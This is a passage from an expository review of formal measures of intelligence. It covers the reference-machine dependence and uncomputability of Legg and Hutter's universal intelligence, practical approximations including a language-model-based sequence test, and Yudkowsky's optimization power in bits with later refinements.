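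Müller tried to judge how natural a machine is by how easily other machines can imitate it. His peculiar machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the peculiar one, because those bits must include the whole record of coin tosses. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, a random process should rarely arrive at them. Müller therefore feeds random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine behaves like some machine, possibly a different one, and the process moves to that machine if it is universal. If the process settled into stable long-run proportions, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is. Averaging over all machines, using these shares as weights, would then give a complexity that didn't depend on any particular machine.

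Müller proves that no such stable proportions exist. He constructs an endless series of universal machines, each a slightly modified copy of the one before. The first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so a process that starts at the first machine has at least this chance of following the series forever without returning.

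Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Strings are only names, and different people can encode the same things in different strings. For any machine, there is another that gives the same outputs under different names. A method that treats all namings alike has to give infinitely many strings the same probability, which is impossible unless that probability is zero. He finds some restricted collections of machines in which the process settles. One of them uses a special string that resets the machine whenever it appears in the input. But each such collection has renamed versions that work just as well, so choosing between them is again arbitrary.

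Müller concludes from this that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. His theorems concern one particular process, so they do not prove this general conclusion. His argument is a good one against using symmetry to find the right machine, but it does not rule out other reasons for choosing one, such as a fact about physics. The measure would then depend on that fact.

Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translations to and from a trusted one. Neither direction is a strong enough requirement alone. Running the original machine on a dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits if ε is 1/1,024, so requiring a short translation in this direction excludes very little. In the other direction, simulating the dogmatic machine on the original one requires a description of the original machine, the enforced policy and ε. This description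 can be long if the policy is complicated, but "always do nothing" takes only a few instructions. A limit loose enough to admit both LISP and Python would probably also admit a machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing.

A very strict limit on translation length would rule out almost every machine. The invariance theorem guarantees that no score changes by more than 10 percent only if the translations take less than 0.14 bits, and every real translation takes at least one bit. Leike and Hutter raise a more basic objection, that the proposal only replaces the choice of a reference machine with the choice of a trusted machine. Somebody who trusted a dogmatic machine could apply the same test and approve machines close to it.

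A third idea is to require symmetry in the rewards. Leike and Hutter mention priors under which an agent that acts at random scores exactly 1/2. If each environment has the same weight as its mirror image, in which high and low rewards are swapped, then the simplest choice between heaven and hell cancels out. This fixes the midpoint of the scale but doesn't determine how to divide the weight among the mirrored pairs.

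Recent work has not produced a natural reference machine. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies predictors that take a weighted average over all universal machines instead of choosing one. Young proves that any such average is equivalent to choosing a single machine. The converse also holds, so even a bad prior for prediction is an average over all machines with suitable weights. Young's predictor can improve by shifting weight to the machines that best fit a set of data. A measure of intelligence could do the same only if somebody supplied the data, and the scale would then depend on where the data came from. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) takes a related approach, using a language model as the reference. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which builds on AIXI, still lists dogmatic priors as a reason AIXI may never learn to act optimally.

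### Equal weights and elections

If simplicity depends on the machine, one might prefer to give all environments the same weight. This is impossible for infinitely many environments, so Hibbard considers environments with a limited number of internal states and gives equal weight to all those with the same number. He justifies the limit by citing an estimate that the physical universe holds no more than 10^90 bits. He also requires that an environment never return to a state it has left, and defends this condition by the second law of thermodynamics.

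Under these assumptions every agent has the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, a learning algorithm, a human and a coin all score 0.5. The proof pairs environments. If an agent takes a certain action in a certain state and receives a reward of 1, the class also contains an environment that is identical except that the reward at this point is 0. Since the state never occurs twice, the two environments behave the same way until then, and the agent cannot know which one it is in. This holds for every action and every state, so no policy scores higher than any other.

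This proof needs the condition on repeated states, because if states could recur, an agent might learn that an action earns a high reward in a certain state and use that knowledge when the state came back. Still, Hibbard's result shows that equal weights are not automatically neutral. They can amount to assuming that the past is no guide to the future, in which case no agent can be intelligent. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, respond to results of this type by defending a universal bias towards simplicity, which they say allows an algorithm to succeed in all interesting domains. Their argument supports having some bias of this kind, but Leike and Hutter's results concern which one to choose.

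Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary numerical programming language and setting a minimum and a maximum length for the programs. The minimum stops a few very short programs from dominating the score. Built-in arithmetic favours environments that resemble the physical world, where similar situations usually have similar outcomes. This is a sensible way to build a test, and it would exclude the most extreme machines. But Hibbard does not compare the rankings from two such languages. He also admits that any definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions from using our minds in the physical world, so the measure largely loses the independence from a human standpoint that Legg and Hutter wanted.

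Samuel Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* avoids the reference machine by treating environments as voters. When two agents are compared, each environment votes for the one that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that with a finite number of voters, any voting method that meets two mild conditions has a dictator, which here would be a single environment that settled every comparison. That environment would be a poor test of intelligence, because for any agent there is another that earns just as much in it by repeating the first agent's actions and ignoring all observations.

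With infinitely many voters, here the environments, non-dictatorial methods exist. Each is based on a free ultrafilter, a rule that determines which sets of environments are large enough to win. If all the environments are split into two sets, exactly one of the sets wins. A winning set still wins when environments are added to it, the overlap of two winning sets also wins, and no single environment is a winning set. Alexander proves that such a rule ranks all deterministic agents consistently, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The rule doesn't use programs or their lengths.

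But Alexander's comparison gives at best a ranking, or ordinal scale, because an environment's vote counts the same whether the winner earned 10,000 more than the loser or 0.00001 more. He defends this on the grounds that multiplying an environment's rewards by any chosen number gives another environment.

A ranking based on a free ultrafilter is also unusable in practice. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that no one can give an explicit example. Testing agents would not help either, because results in any finite number of environments have no effect on the ranking, whereas a finite number almost completely determines universal intelligence. If the ultrafilter's list contains each environment once, an agent could lose to another in every environment with a complexity below a million bits and still rank higher.

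The choice of ultrafilter is also arbitrary. Suppose one agent does better in the even-numbered environments on the list and another in the odd-numbered ones. Which agent ranks higher then depends on which free ultrafilter is used. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different choices may measure different types of intelligence.

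## Can the score be computed, or at least estimated?

For any fixed reference machine, every agent has one definite universal intelligence, but no program can calculate it. The value exists because the formula adds up infinitely many non-negative terms whose total cannot exceed 1.

The score is hard to compute because each environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program. The obvious way to find that program is to run all programs in order of length until one works. But some programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them (the halting problem). So we can't rule out a short program just because it is still running after a billion steps.

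No cleverer method gets around this, because anyone who could calculate Kolmogorov complexity could also solve the halting problem. Suppose you knew the complexity of every n-bit string. You could run all programs in parallel until, for each string, a program of the known minimum length had printed it. Call the number of steps this takes T. Now suppose a program much shorter than n bits is still running after T steps but eventually stops. Running every program for as long as that one takes would reveal the complexity of every n-bit string. The short program and a few extra instructions could therefore print the first n-bit string with a complexity of at least n. That string would have a description shorter than n bits, which is a contradiction. So a program this short that is still running after T steps never stops, and you can find out whether it halts by running it for T steps.

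### Lower bounds without an error bar

An agent's score Υ can still be approximated from below. Any program for an environment sets a lower limit on the environment's weight, and finding a shorter program raises that limit. If an agent earns 0.6 in an environment with a known 12-bit program, the environment contributes at least 0.6/4,096 to its score. Finding a 10-bit program quadruples this lower limit. Because rewards are never negative, running a computable agent in the environment for longer also raises a lower limit on its expected reward. A program that keeps searching for shorter programs and running the agent for longer, across all environments at once, produces a total that rises towards the agent's score and never exceeds it.

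This procedure works for Leike and Hutter's version of the score, in which an environment may stop responding and give no further rewards. Legg and Hutter's original version allows only environments that respond forever, and no finite run can confirm that an environment does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves a related result about Solomonoff's predictor. A computer can approximate the predictor's probabilities from below if the predictor averages over all programs, but if it averages only over programs whose output never ends, then on some reference machines no ordinary computer can approximate them, even if it doesn't have to know how large its error is.

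Leike compares an approximation, where one exists, to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer whenever you stop it. The answer is close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

A proof by contradiction shows why no better guarantee is possible. It uses environments that give the maximum reward whatever the agent does and differ only in the serial number they display. Suppose a program could reduce its error below any chosen bound and confirm that it had done so. Once the error was below 2^−(n+1), the search would have found a program of at most n bits for every one of these environments that has one, because otherwise the missing weight would be larger than the error. The first serial number without such a program would therefore belong to an environment with a complexity above n. But this procedure is itself a program for that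 environment, and only the number n in it changes. Since n takes few bits to write down (about 20 for n = 1,000,000), the environment would have a description far shorter than n bits for large enough n. This contradicts its complexity being above n, so no such program can exist.

The score can be bounded crudely. The weights add up to at most 1, so if the environments in which an agent's reward is known have a combined weight of 0.7, the rest can add no more than 0.3 to its score. But the weights' true total is below 1 by an amount that nobody can calculate exactly, so this margin of error never shrinks to zero.

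The highest possible score is in some ways easier to approximate than the agent that achieves it. Leike proves that a computer can approximate the highest attainable expected reward in the limit, but cannot in general do the same for AIXI's choices, because it would have to establish whether two actions are exactly tied. An agent that accepts an almost optimal action avoids this problem.

### How much do complex environments count?

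Alexander objects that environments of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the score. Each more complex environment has a weight below 10^−30, but the objection depends on their combined weight.

Describing an environment that displays a string of m random bits takes m bits for the string, a few more to state m, and a fixed number c for everything else. There are 2^m such strings, which cancels the factor of 2^−m in their weights, so their combined weight depends only on c and the number of bits needed to state m. An efficient code states m in about log₂ m + 2 log₂ log₂ m bits, so the combined weight is about 2^−c/(m(log₂ m)²). Summing over all m above n gives about 0.7 × 2^−c/log₂ n. Without the factor of 2^−c, this is 0.10 for n = 100 and 0.05 for n = 10,000. Halving it again would require raising n to 100 million.

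The total weight above n shrinks even more slowly than this, so slowly that no computable bound that falls to zero can stay above it. Suppose a program computed such a bound, and the bound fell below 2^−k at complexity n. Then k would be enough to specify n, and k takes only about 2 log₂ k bits to state. The environments that display slightly more than n random bits would therefore have a total weight of about 1/k² times a constant, and most of them would be more complex than n bits. For k = 100, this weight is one ten-thousandth of the constant, while the bound is below 2^−100. For large enough k, the constant no longer matters and the weight exceeds the bound.

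Alexander's figure of 100 bits has no general justification. On Hibbard's rigged machine, a single environment carries nearly all the weight. On a machine with a wordy programming language, there may be hardly any environments below 100 bits. No general procedure can determine how high the threshold must be to leave out only a given fraction of the weight.

However, many complex environments are simple tasks with irrelevant random details added, such as the coin-guessing game played beside a string of digits. A milder version of Alexander's objection may therefore still hold, namely that simple tasks dominate the score even where simple environments do not. *Artificiality's First Exam* also argues that simple, uninteresting environments dominate the measure, and proposes looking at the complexity of the solution instead of the environment.

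### Almost optimal by lookup table

Although AIXI is uncomputable, some computable agents score almost as high. Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent and any margin, however small, there is a computable agent whose score differs from the first agent's by less than that margin. The computable agent follows a table of the first agent's actions for every possible history up to step k, then repeats one arbitrary action. Later rewards count for less, so if k is large enough, what happens after step k changes the score by less than the margin.

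The table can be enormous. Suppose each step's reward counts half as much as the one before and the environment has four possible responses. Coming within 0.001 of AIXI then takes 10 steps and about 350,000 entries. If each reward instead counts 95 percent as much as the one before, getting that close takes 135 steps and about 6 × 10^80 entries, more than common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

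The theorem also doesn't provide a way to fill in the table. Each finite table is computable, since a program can contain it, but no single program can produce the right tables for all values of k. The theorem does show that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. None reaches it exactly, so for every computable agent there is another that scores higher. Computable agents can also score arbitrarily close to the minimum without reaching it.

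### Tests modelled on the formula

A tester can estimate the score without calculating Kolmogorov complexity. Leike and Hutter point out an equivalent, though not identical, way to weight environments by feeding the reference machine random bits and seeing which environment results. Short programs come up more often, so their environments count for more. The tester can draw programs at random, run the agent in each resulting environment and average the rewards.

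Shane Legg and Joel Veness built a test of this type, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2013). They sampled programs in a very small programming language to serve as environments and compared agents on them, including a random agent, versions of Q-learning (a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each situation) and an approximation of AIXI. A test like this needs a time limit, because some sampled programs never respond. With 10,000 independent environments and rewards between 0 and 1, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.005. This error applies only to a time-limited version of the score on one small language, and it doesn't account for what slower programs would have done with more time.

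In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed another test, which adjusts the complexity of the environments to the subject's results and can be stopped at any time. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version on people and on the Q-learning algorithm in 2011, and both did about equally well. Small artificial environments may be too narrow to reveal what people are good at, or people may lose their advantage when a task has nothing to do with what they know. Either way, the result supports Legg and Hutter's doubt that people would score much higher than some learning algorithms.

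A third line of work drops interaction. In the C-test, which Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998, the subject continues a series of letters. Programs in a minimal language generated the series, and the shortest program found for a series determined its difficulty. The test excluded ambiguous series such as a, b, b, c, c. The next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, or d if every letter after the first appears twice, and the two rules are about equally simple.

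### A language model as the reference machine

*Artificiality's First Exam* revives the C-test, using language models as both test subjects and reference machines. It measures difficulty with Kt, the computer scientist Leonid Levin's variant of Kolmogorov complexity. Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, and takes the lowest total over all programs that produce the answer. For example, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 30 bits, while a 28-bit program that runs for 2 steps has a total of 29. Kt is computable because a search can abandon any program that has run too long to have the lowest total. Each additional bit of Kt also doubles the worst-case running time of Levin's search method, which tries all programs but gives short ones more time.

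In the new test, programs are instructions in English. An instruction's length in bits depends on the probability the reference model assigns to its words given the start of the sequence, so a more predictable hint has fewer bits. In one item, the hint "Hamlet soliloquy" is 37 bits long under Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, and the time needed to use it brings the difficulty to 46 bits. If the model can continue a sequence without a hint, the instruction length is zero and the difficulty depends only on the time.

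Another language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, generated 151 items. Of these, 107 gave consistent answers, and 71 had no rival rule that was about as simple. Only the 51 that Qwen3-14B could continue, with a hint where necessary, were certified for the main analysis. Twelve language models then attempted the test. Their success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. This is good evidence that the measure predicts which items are hard for models, although the number of characters in the simplest full description of a sequence did nearly as well, with a correlation of −0.70. With a weaker reference machine, Qwen3-8B, only 32 items qualified and the correlation was −0.53.

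A model's ability is the difficulty at which its estimated success rate is 50 percent. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell to two thirds at 129 bits and to one third at 190, which puts its ability at about 160 bits. The ability of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic, was about 87 bits. Unlike universal intelligence, this scale has no upper limit. *Artificiality's First Exam* describes it as a ratio scale and tests this by comparing three reference machines. If the machines differ only in their unit, the abilities they assign should be proportional to each other. The correlations were at least 0.985, and the fitted lines passed close enough to the origin to be consistent with a common zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated ability is between 1.8 and 2.0 times that of Claude Haiku 4.5 on all three machines.

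This result is better than anything the theory of universal intelligence offers, but the evidence for it is thin. The hardest item certified with Qwen3-8B was at 190 bits, yet the estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability made with that model is about 240 bits, well outside the range of the test. All three reference machines are language models, and two belong to the same family, so their agreement is weak evidence about what a very different machine would show. There was also some sign of bias. On 28 items that both Qwen3-14B and a Microsoft model, Phi-4-reasoning, had certified, each model's difficulty ratings predicted its successes better than the other's did. For the other twelve models, the two sets of ratings predicted success about equally well.

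Making the test practical required large compromises. Its subjects do not act in an environment or explore, and its items come from English and mostly Western culture. Kt is computable in principle, but searching every possible English instruction is infeasible, so the test uses the instruction with the lowest Kt that a language model finds. The reported difficulties are therefore upper bounds, and an item may be easier than its reported difficulty suggests. Three of the 51 items had a simpler reading than the intended one. Excluding flawed items of this kind strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

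### Counting what a system can produce

Another substitute still uses Kolmogorov complexity but relies on it less. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) defines the "intelligence density" of a system as log N/C, where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its complete description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits to describe, so its density is roughly 0.01. Long multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe but works for numbers of any length. Its density for two n-digit numbers is about 6.6n/800, which exceeds 8 at a thousand digits and keeps growing with n.

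Choi says a system "knows" a domain if its density grows without limit as the domain gets larger. A lookup table does not meet this condition because it needs more storage for every new answer. The almost optimal table in Leike and Hutter's theorem would have a density close to zero, despite its high universal intelligence.

Testing for independence seems to require lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity, but Chaitin's incompleteness theorem implies that any given formal system can prove such bounds only up to some fixed size. Choi avoids this problem by looking only at rates of growth. A program of fixed size cannot compress most long inputs by much, so its outputs for different inputs will usually share little information if they preserve the information in the inputs. This shows that the density grows without limit, though its exact value remains unknown.

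The drawback is that the definition discards most of the numerical information. Storing a neural network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles its density without changing its classification. Choi classes addition algorithms, chess engines, language models and human brains as systems that know their domains. The definition also ignores correctness, so a system that gives wrong answers can count as highly intelligent. By the formula, even a program that repeats its input would qualify, because it has a fixed length and an unlimited number of independent outputs. Choi supports the definition with worked examples and arguments, not experiments. The definition may help distinguish memorisation from generalisation, but "unlimited" refers to larger problems for one fixed system, not to successive machines becoming more intelligent over time.

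### What uncomputability does to a growth claim

A claim that universal intelligence is accelerating can be true even though the scores are uncomputable. Once the reference machine is fixed, three successive agents have definite scores, and the second gain is either larger than the first or it isn't. If the agents are computable and their scores can be approximated from below, longer calculations will eventually settle on the right answer unless the two gains are exactly equal, but nobody will be able to tell when they have settled.

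The estimates at any given time can be misleading. Suppose the lower bounds for three agents are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35. The gains of 0.05 and 0.10 look like acceleration, but the true scores could be 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45, with gains of 0.10 and 0.05, which would mean progress is slowing. An upper bound on the missing weight could rule this out only if it were small compared with the gains. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring a time-limited score on sampled environments, where ordinary statistics apply. Any acceleration they found would apply only to that score, and a longer time limit could still reverse the result.

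## How does optimization power turn success into bits?

Universal intelligence averages an agent's rewards over infinitely many tasks, whereas optimization power measures how unlikely it is that chance would have done as well as the agent did in a single result. Yudkowsky set out the idea in two blog posts, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Optimization power requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from the agent's point of view, and an outcome measure, which gives the size of any set of outcomes. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, the simplest measure counts the outcomes in the set.

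To calculate the score, one finds the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

Optimization power = −log₂ (size of the set of outcomes at least as good / size of the set of all outcomes)

Suppose an agent controls a machine with 20 on-off switches and prefers settings that make the machine run faster. The switches have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings. If the agent finds the 1,024th best setting, one setting in 1,024 is at least as good, so the result is worth 10 bits. The best setting is worth 20 bits, and the worst is worth 0 because every setting is at least as good.

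Yudkowsky accepts that optimization power can be measured exactly only in small, formal problems, and treats the definition as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. One of his examples is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange those atoms would produce a car of any kind, let alone one as good as a Corolla, but nobody can calculate that fraction.

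He also treats the number of bits as evidence. Without an optimizer, a 10-bit result has a probability of 1/1,024, so seeing that result suggests that an optimizer was at work. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of only 10 bits is evidence that there is none.

The inference also fails if somebody makes up the preferences afterwards. Thirty coin tosses always produce some sequence, and that sequence counts as 30 bits of optimization if we assume a mind wanted exactly that one. Yudkowsky therefore requires that the assumed preferences let us describe or predict events more briefly than we could without them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) later offered a measure of how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal.

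### The case for the logarithm

Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because the improbabilities are enormous. Randomly reordering the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also makes bits from independent tasks add up, which is more important for measuring growth.

Suppose the agent's result on one panel is among the best 1/1,024 of settings, and its result on a second, unrelated panel is among the best 1/8. The probability that random settings would do at least as well on both is 1/1,024 × 1/8, or 1/8,192. The combined result is 13 bits, the sum of 10 bits for the first panel and 3 for the second. Lengths add in the same way, which is the usual reason for giving them a ratio scale. Optimization power also has a natural zero, which is a result that every possible outcome would at least match. Changing the base of the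 logarithm changes only the unit, so all ratios stay the same. Natural logarithms, for example, give the result in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

This argument assumes that one pair of results is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on both panels. Bits don't add exactly if a better result on one panel can make up for a worse result on the other, as a single ranking of pairs usually allows. Suppose the agent earns 10 bits on each of two 20-switch panels, and we rank pairs of settings by their total bits. A pair with 15 bits on one panel and 5 on the other now counts as equally good. About 14 times as many pairs as before are at least as good as the agent's, so the combined result is worth about 16 bits instead of 20.

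Even when bits do add across tasks, they measure how much an agent has achieved rather than how capable it is. An agent that scores 10 bits on one panel scores 20 on two identical panels, though its ability hasn't changed. Bits are like the distance a runner has covered, which increases with every lap even if the runner's speed stays the same.

Dividing by the number of tasks removes this effect, but only if people agree on how to count them. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue has to find new good moves in every game, whereas its programmers solved the problem once, when they wrote the program. People tend to be impressed that the programmers wrote it and give little credit for each additional game. A hundred games therefore count as a hundred tasks when measuring Deep Blue, but as one when measuring its programmers.

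### From optimization to intelligence

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the number of bits an agent achieves on an arbitrary task. His definition also requires the agent to optimize across many domains and use resources efficiently.

Requiring breadth rules out an agent that excels at one game and can do nothing else. Yudkowsky also wants to give credit for solutions that cross the boundaries of a problem. Snatching the opponent's queen off the board is illegal in chess, but outside the game a similar shortcut may be a sign of intelligence. However, he doesn't specify which domains count or how much weight each should have. Toby, a commenter, pointed out this gap in a comment on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), and suggested that the domains cannot include every possible problem because of the no-free-lunch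 theorems. Legg and Hutter's weights are one answer, but they have all the difficulties that come with a reference machine.

Economy matters because a rare result can be easy to produce. Toby compared two tasks, each requiring 10 million bits of output. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only all zeros and all ones qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a music file that sounds good. Millions of times as many strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits. Yet the second task is far harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

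Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has already seen the short program. A searcher who could only submit random strings and learn whether each was acceptable would find the first task harder than the second. He concluded that impressiveness is a more complicated notion, which should be built from optimization power. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it implies that bits don't measure how difficult a task is for an agent that can reason about it.

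Another commenter, on *Optimization*, pointed out that if resources don't count, exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm. On the panel, it scores the full 20 bits by trying all 1,048,576 settings. In that post, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. This would give natural selection a low score despite its achievements. He estimates that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better designs than biology has.

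The economist Robin Hanson objected that "dividing by the resources used" makes little sense. He proposed describing a system with a production function, a formula for how output depends on various inputs, and asking how much output an extra unit of each input would add. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky agreed that division was naive. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably much better designed. Blind search needs about a trillion random tries to match a 40-bit result, so the first mind might be doing little better than guessing. Matching an 80-bit result would take about a trillion trillion tries, so the second mind must be doing much better than guessing.

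Dividing by resources also requires a single total for them. Computing operations can be added together, but adding them to memory, time or experience requires an exchange rate. Market prices provide one for an economy. Yudkowsky objected that this relies on the valuations of the traders who set the prices, so the measure will be wrong if they value things badly. A more capable system might also value the same resources quite differently. Some inputs have no obvious quantity, such as the memories a writer draws on for an essay.

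He ended by calling the division a "handwaving" way of saying that resources matter. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. This ordering can't compare a mind that achieves more with one that uses less, and it gives no numbers for calculating growth.

When the number of tries is the only resource counted, we can account for it by comparing an agent with blind search. Random search needs 1,024 tries on average to find a 10-bit result on the panel. An agent that finds one in 16 tries has reduced the search by a factor of 64, or 6 bits. This method subtracts the logarithm of the number of tries instead of dividing by the number itself, so the second mind in Yudkowsky's example would rank far above the first. But it still assumes every try uses the same resources, and it ignores the thinking an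 agent does between tries.

### Chance and strength of preference

Yudkowsky's basic formula scores an outcome after it has happened, so it doesn't include the uncertainty an agent usually has about what its action will lead to. It also doesn't include how much more the agent likes one outcome than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) examines several ways to account for both.

The first change is to replace counting with a default distribution *p*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. The optimization power of an outcome *x* is then

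OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome drawn from *p* is at least as good as *x*).

If all outcomes are equally likely by default, this reduces to the original definition. The second best of eight outcomes is then worth −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. But if the panel would end up in its best setting half the time by default, that setting is worth 1 bit instead of 20.

An action *a* leads to outcome *x* with probability *p*ₐ(*x*), and its optimization power is the expected number of bits:

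OP(*a*) = Σ *p*ₐ(*x*) · OP(*x*), where the sum runs over all outcomes.

If all settings are equally likely by default, an action with an even chance of producing the best or the worst setting scores 10 bits, the same as an action that always produces the 1,024th best. The agent may strongly prefer the safe action, but a preference ordering doesn't show how strong its preferences are.

A utility function *u* does contain this information, because it assigns numbers to outcomes. These numbers have only an interval scale, so adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves the preferences unchanged. A sensible measure of optimization should therefore be unaffected by these changes.

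One attempt to meet this condition measures each utility from the worst one, *u*_min, and finds what fraction of the default expected utility above that minimum comes from outcomes at least as good as *x*:

OP_u(*x*) = −log₂ [Σ *p*(*y*)(*u*(*y*) − *u*_min) over outcomes *y* at least as good as *x* / the same sum over all outcomes].

Rescaling the utilities leaves this fraction unchanged, but the score now depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome cannot happen. Adding a catastrophe with zero probability changes the score, because almost all the utility above the minimum then comes from avoiding that catastrophe. The formula also fails at its original purpose. Intuitively, the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best, but it always gets 0 bits because the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum.

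John Wentworth's approach turns the utilities into a probability distribution, *q*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / Σ 2^*u*(*y*), so that an outcome with one more unit of utility is twice as probable. One can then measure the average number of bits needed to describe the agent's outcomes with a code designed for *q*. This number, called the cross-entropy, is

−Σ *p*ₐ(*x*) log₂ *q*(*x*) = log₂ Σ 2^*u*(*y*) − expected utility of *a*.

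The first term on the right is the same for every action, so minimising the description length is the same as maximising expected utility. Each additional unit of utility saves one bit. Multiplying all utilities by 10 multiplies the differences in description length between actions by 10 without changing the preferences. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that this makes the result unsuitable as a measure of optimization. None of the variants it considers both uses utilities and avoids these problems.

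### Comparing an agent with random policies

Scoring outcomes can also reward luck. A lottery winner achieves a one-in-a-million outcome, worth 20 bits, by a method that works no better for them than for any other buyer. Yudkowsky suggested comparing plans instead, by counting how few possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy applies this idea to whole policies. Kosoy and Appel (2021) define a version of her measure in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of agents that are part of the physical world they reason about. Leaving out the parts specific to that theory, and using utilities where they use losses, the score of a policy π is

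*g*(π) = −log₂ P(a random policy has an expected utility at least as high as π's).

The calculation needs a utility function, a prior over possible worlds to compute expected utilities, and a distribution for drawing random policies. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent's, the agent scores 10 bits. The lottery winner gets no extra bits for winning, because the policy of buying a ticket has the same expected utility whether or not the ticket wins.

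Kosoy and Appel suggest using simplicity priors, which make simple policies more likely to come up in the random draws. Changing the reference machine then multiplies or divides each policy's probability by at most a constant factor. Because the score is a logarithm, it changes by only a limited number of bits if the utility function and the prior over worlds stay the same. For universal intelligence, the same change can multiply or divide the score by a huge factor.

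The random draws can include the agent's own policy, so a policy's score can't exceed its own improbability in bits. This guards against the dogmatic priors that undermine universal intelligence. A prior over worlds might make doing nothing the best policy, but "always do nothing" is a short program on any ordinary machine, so random draws would produce it often and its score would be low. For the same reason, a capable agent whose policy has a short program can't get a high score, however well it performs.

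### The best of sixteen random tries

These definitions can give different numbers for the same procedure. Suppose an agent draws 16 outcomes at random from the default distribution and keeps the best, and that there are so many possible outcomes that ties are rare.

The expected optimization power of the best of 16 random outcomes is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/16 = 3.38 nats, or 4.9 bits. The optimization power of one random outcome, in nats, has the same distribution as the lifetime, in years, of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment and lasts one year on average. The best of 16 outcomes then corresponds to the last of 16 bulbs to fail. On average, the first failure comes after 1/16 of a year, the second 1/15 of a year later, and so on until the last bulb, which takes a full year more. Adding these waits gives the sum above.

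Another approach is to measure how far the agent has shifted the probabilities of all the outcomes. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the default probability for each outcome, then averages over the outcomes the agent produces. Keeping the best of 16 makes the very best outcomes 16 times as likely. If everything the agent produced became that much likelier, the divergence would be ln 16 = 2.77 nats. But lower-ranked outcomes gain less or become rarer, which lowers the average by 15/16 of a nat, to 1.84 nats. This is 2.6 bits, little more than half the first answer.

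A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes a third measure. It is the expected optimization power minus the value it would have if the agent's own distribution were the default. Without ties, the subtracted value is always 1 nat, so the result is 2.38 nats, or 3.4 bits.

| Procedure | Expected optimization power | After subtracting the agent's own baseline | Divergence from the default |
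|---|---|---|---|
| One random outcome | 1.44 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Best of 16 | 4.88 bits | 3.43 bits | 2.65 bits |
| Best of 256 | 8.84 bits | 7.39 bits | 6.56 bits |

The first row shows a problem with the expected version of Yudkowsky's measure. The score for a single outcome has a natural zero, but an agent that takes one random outcome, and so does no optimizing, scores 1.44 bits on average. Over 100 independent tasks, it would score about 144 bits in total.

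Going from 16 tries to 256 adds between 3.9 and 4.0 bits on all three measures. The ratio between the two scores depends on the measure, just as the ratio between two temperatures depends on whether they are in Celsius or kelvin. The score grows by a factor of 1.8 on the first measure, 2.2 on the second and 2.5 on the third, so the larger search has more than twice the optimization power of the smaller one only on the last two.

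## Which choices change the number of bits?

A score in bits depends on which outcomes are possible, how much weight each one gets, what the agent prefers and what would have happened without it. Yudkowsky's definition leaves these choices open. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong quoted the usual explanation that a one-in-a-million solution would take a million random tries to match, and asked what exactly a random try is.

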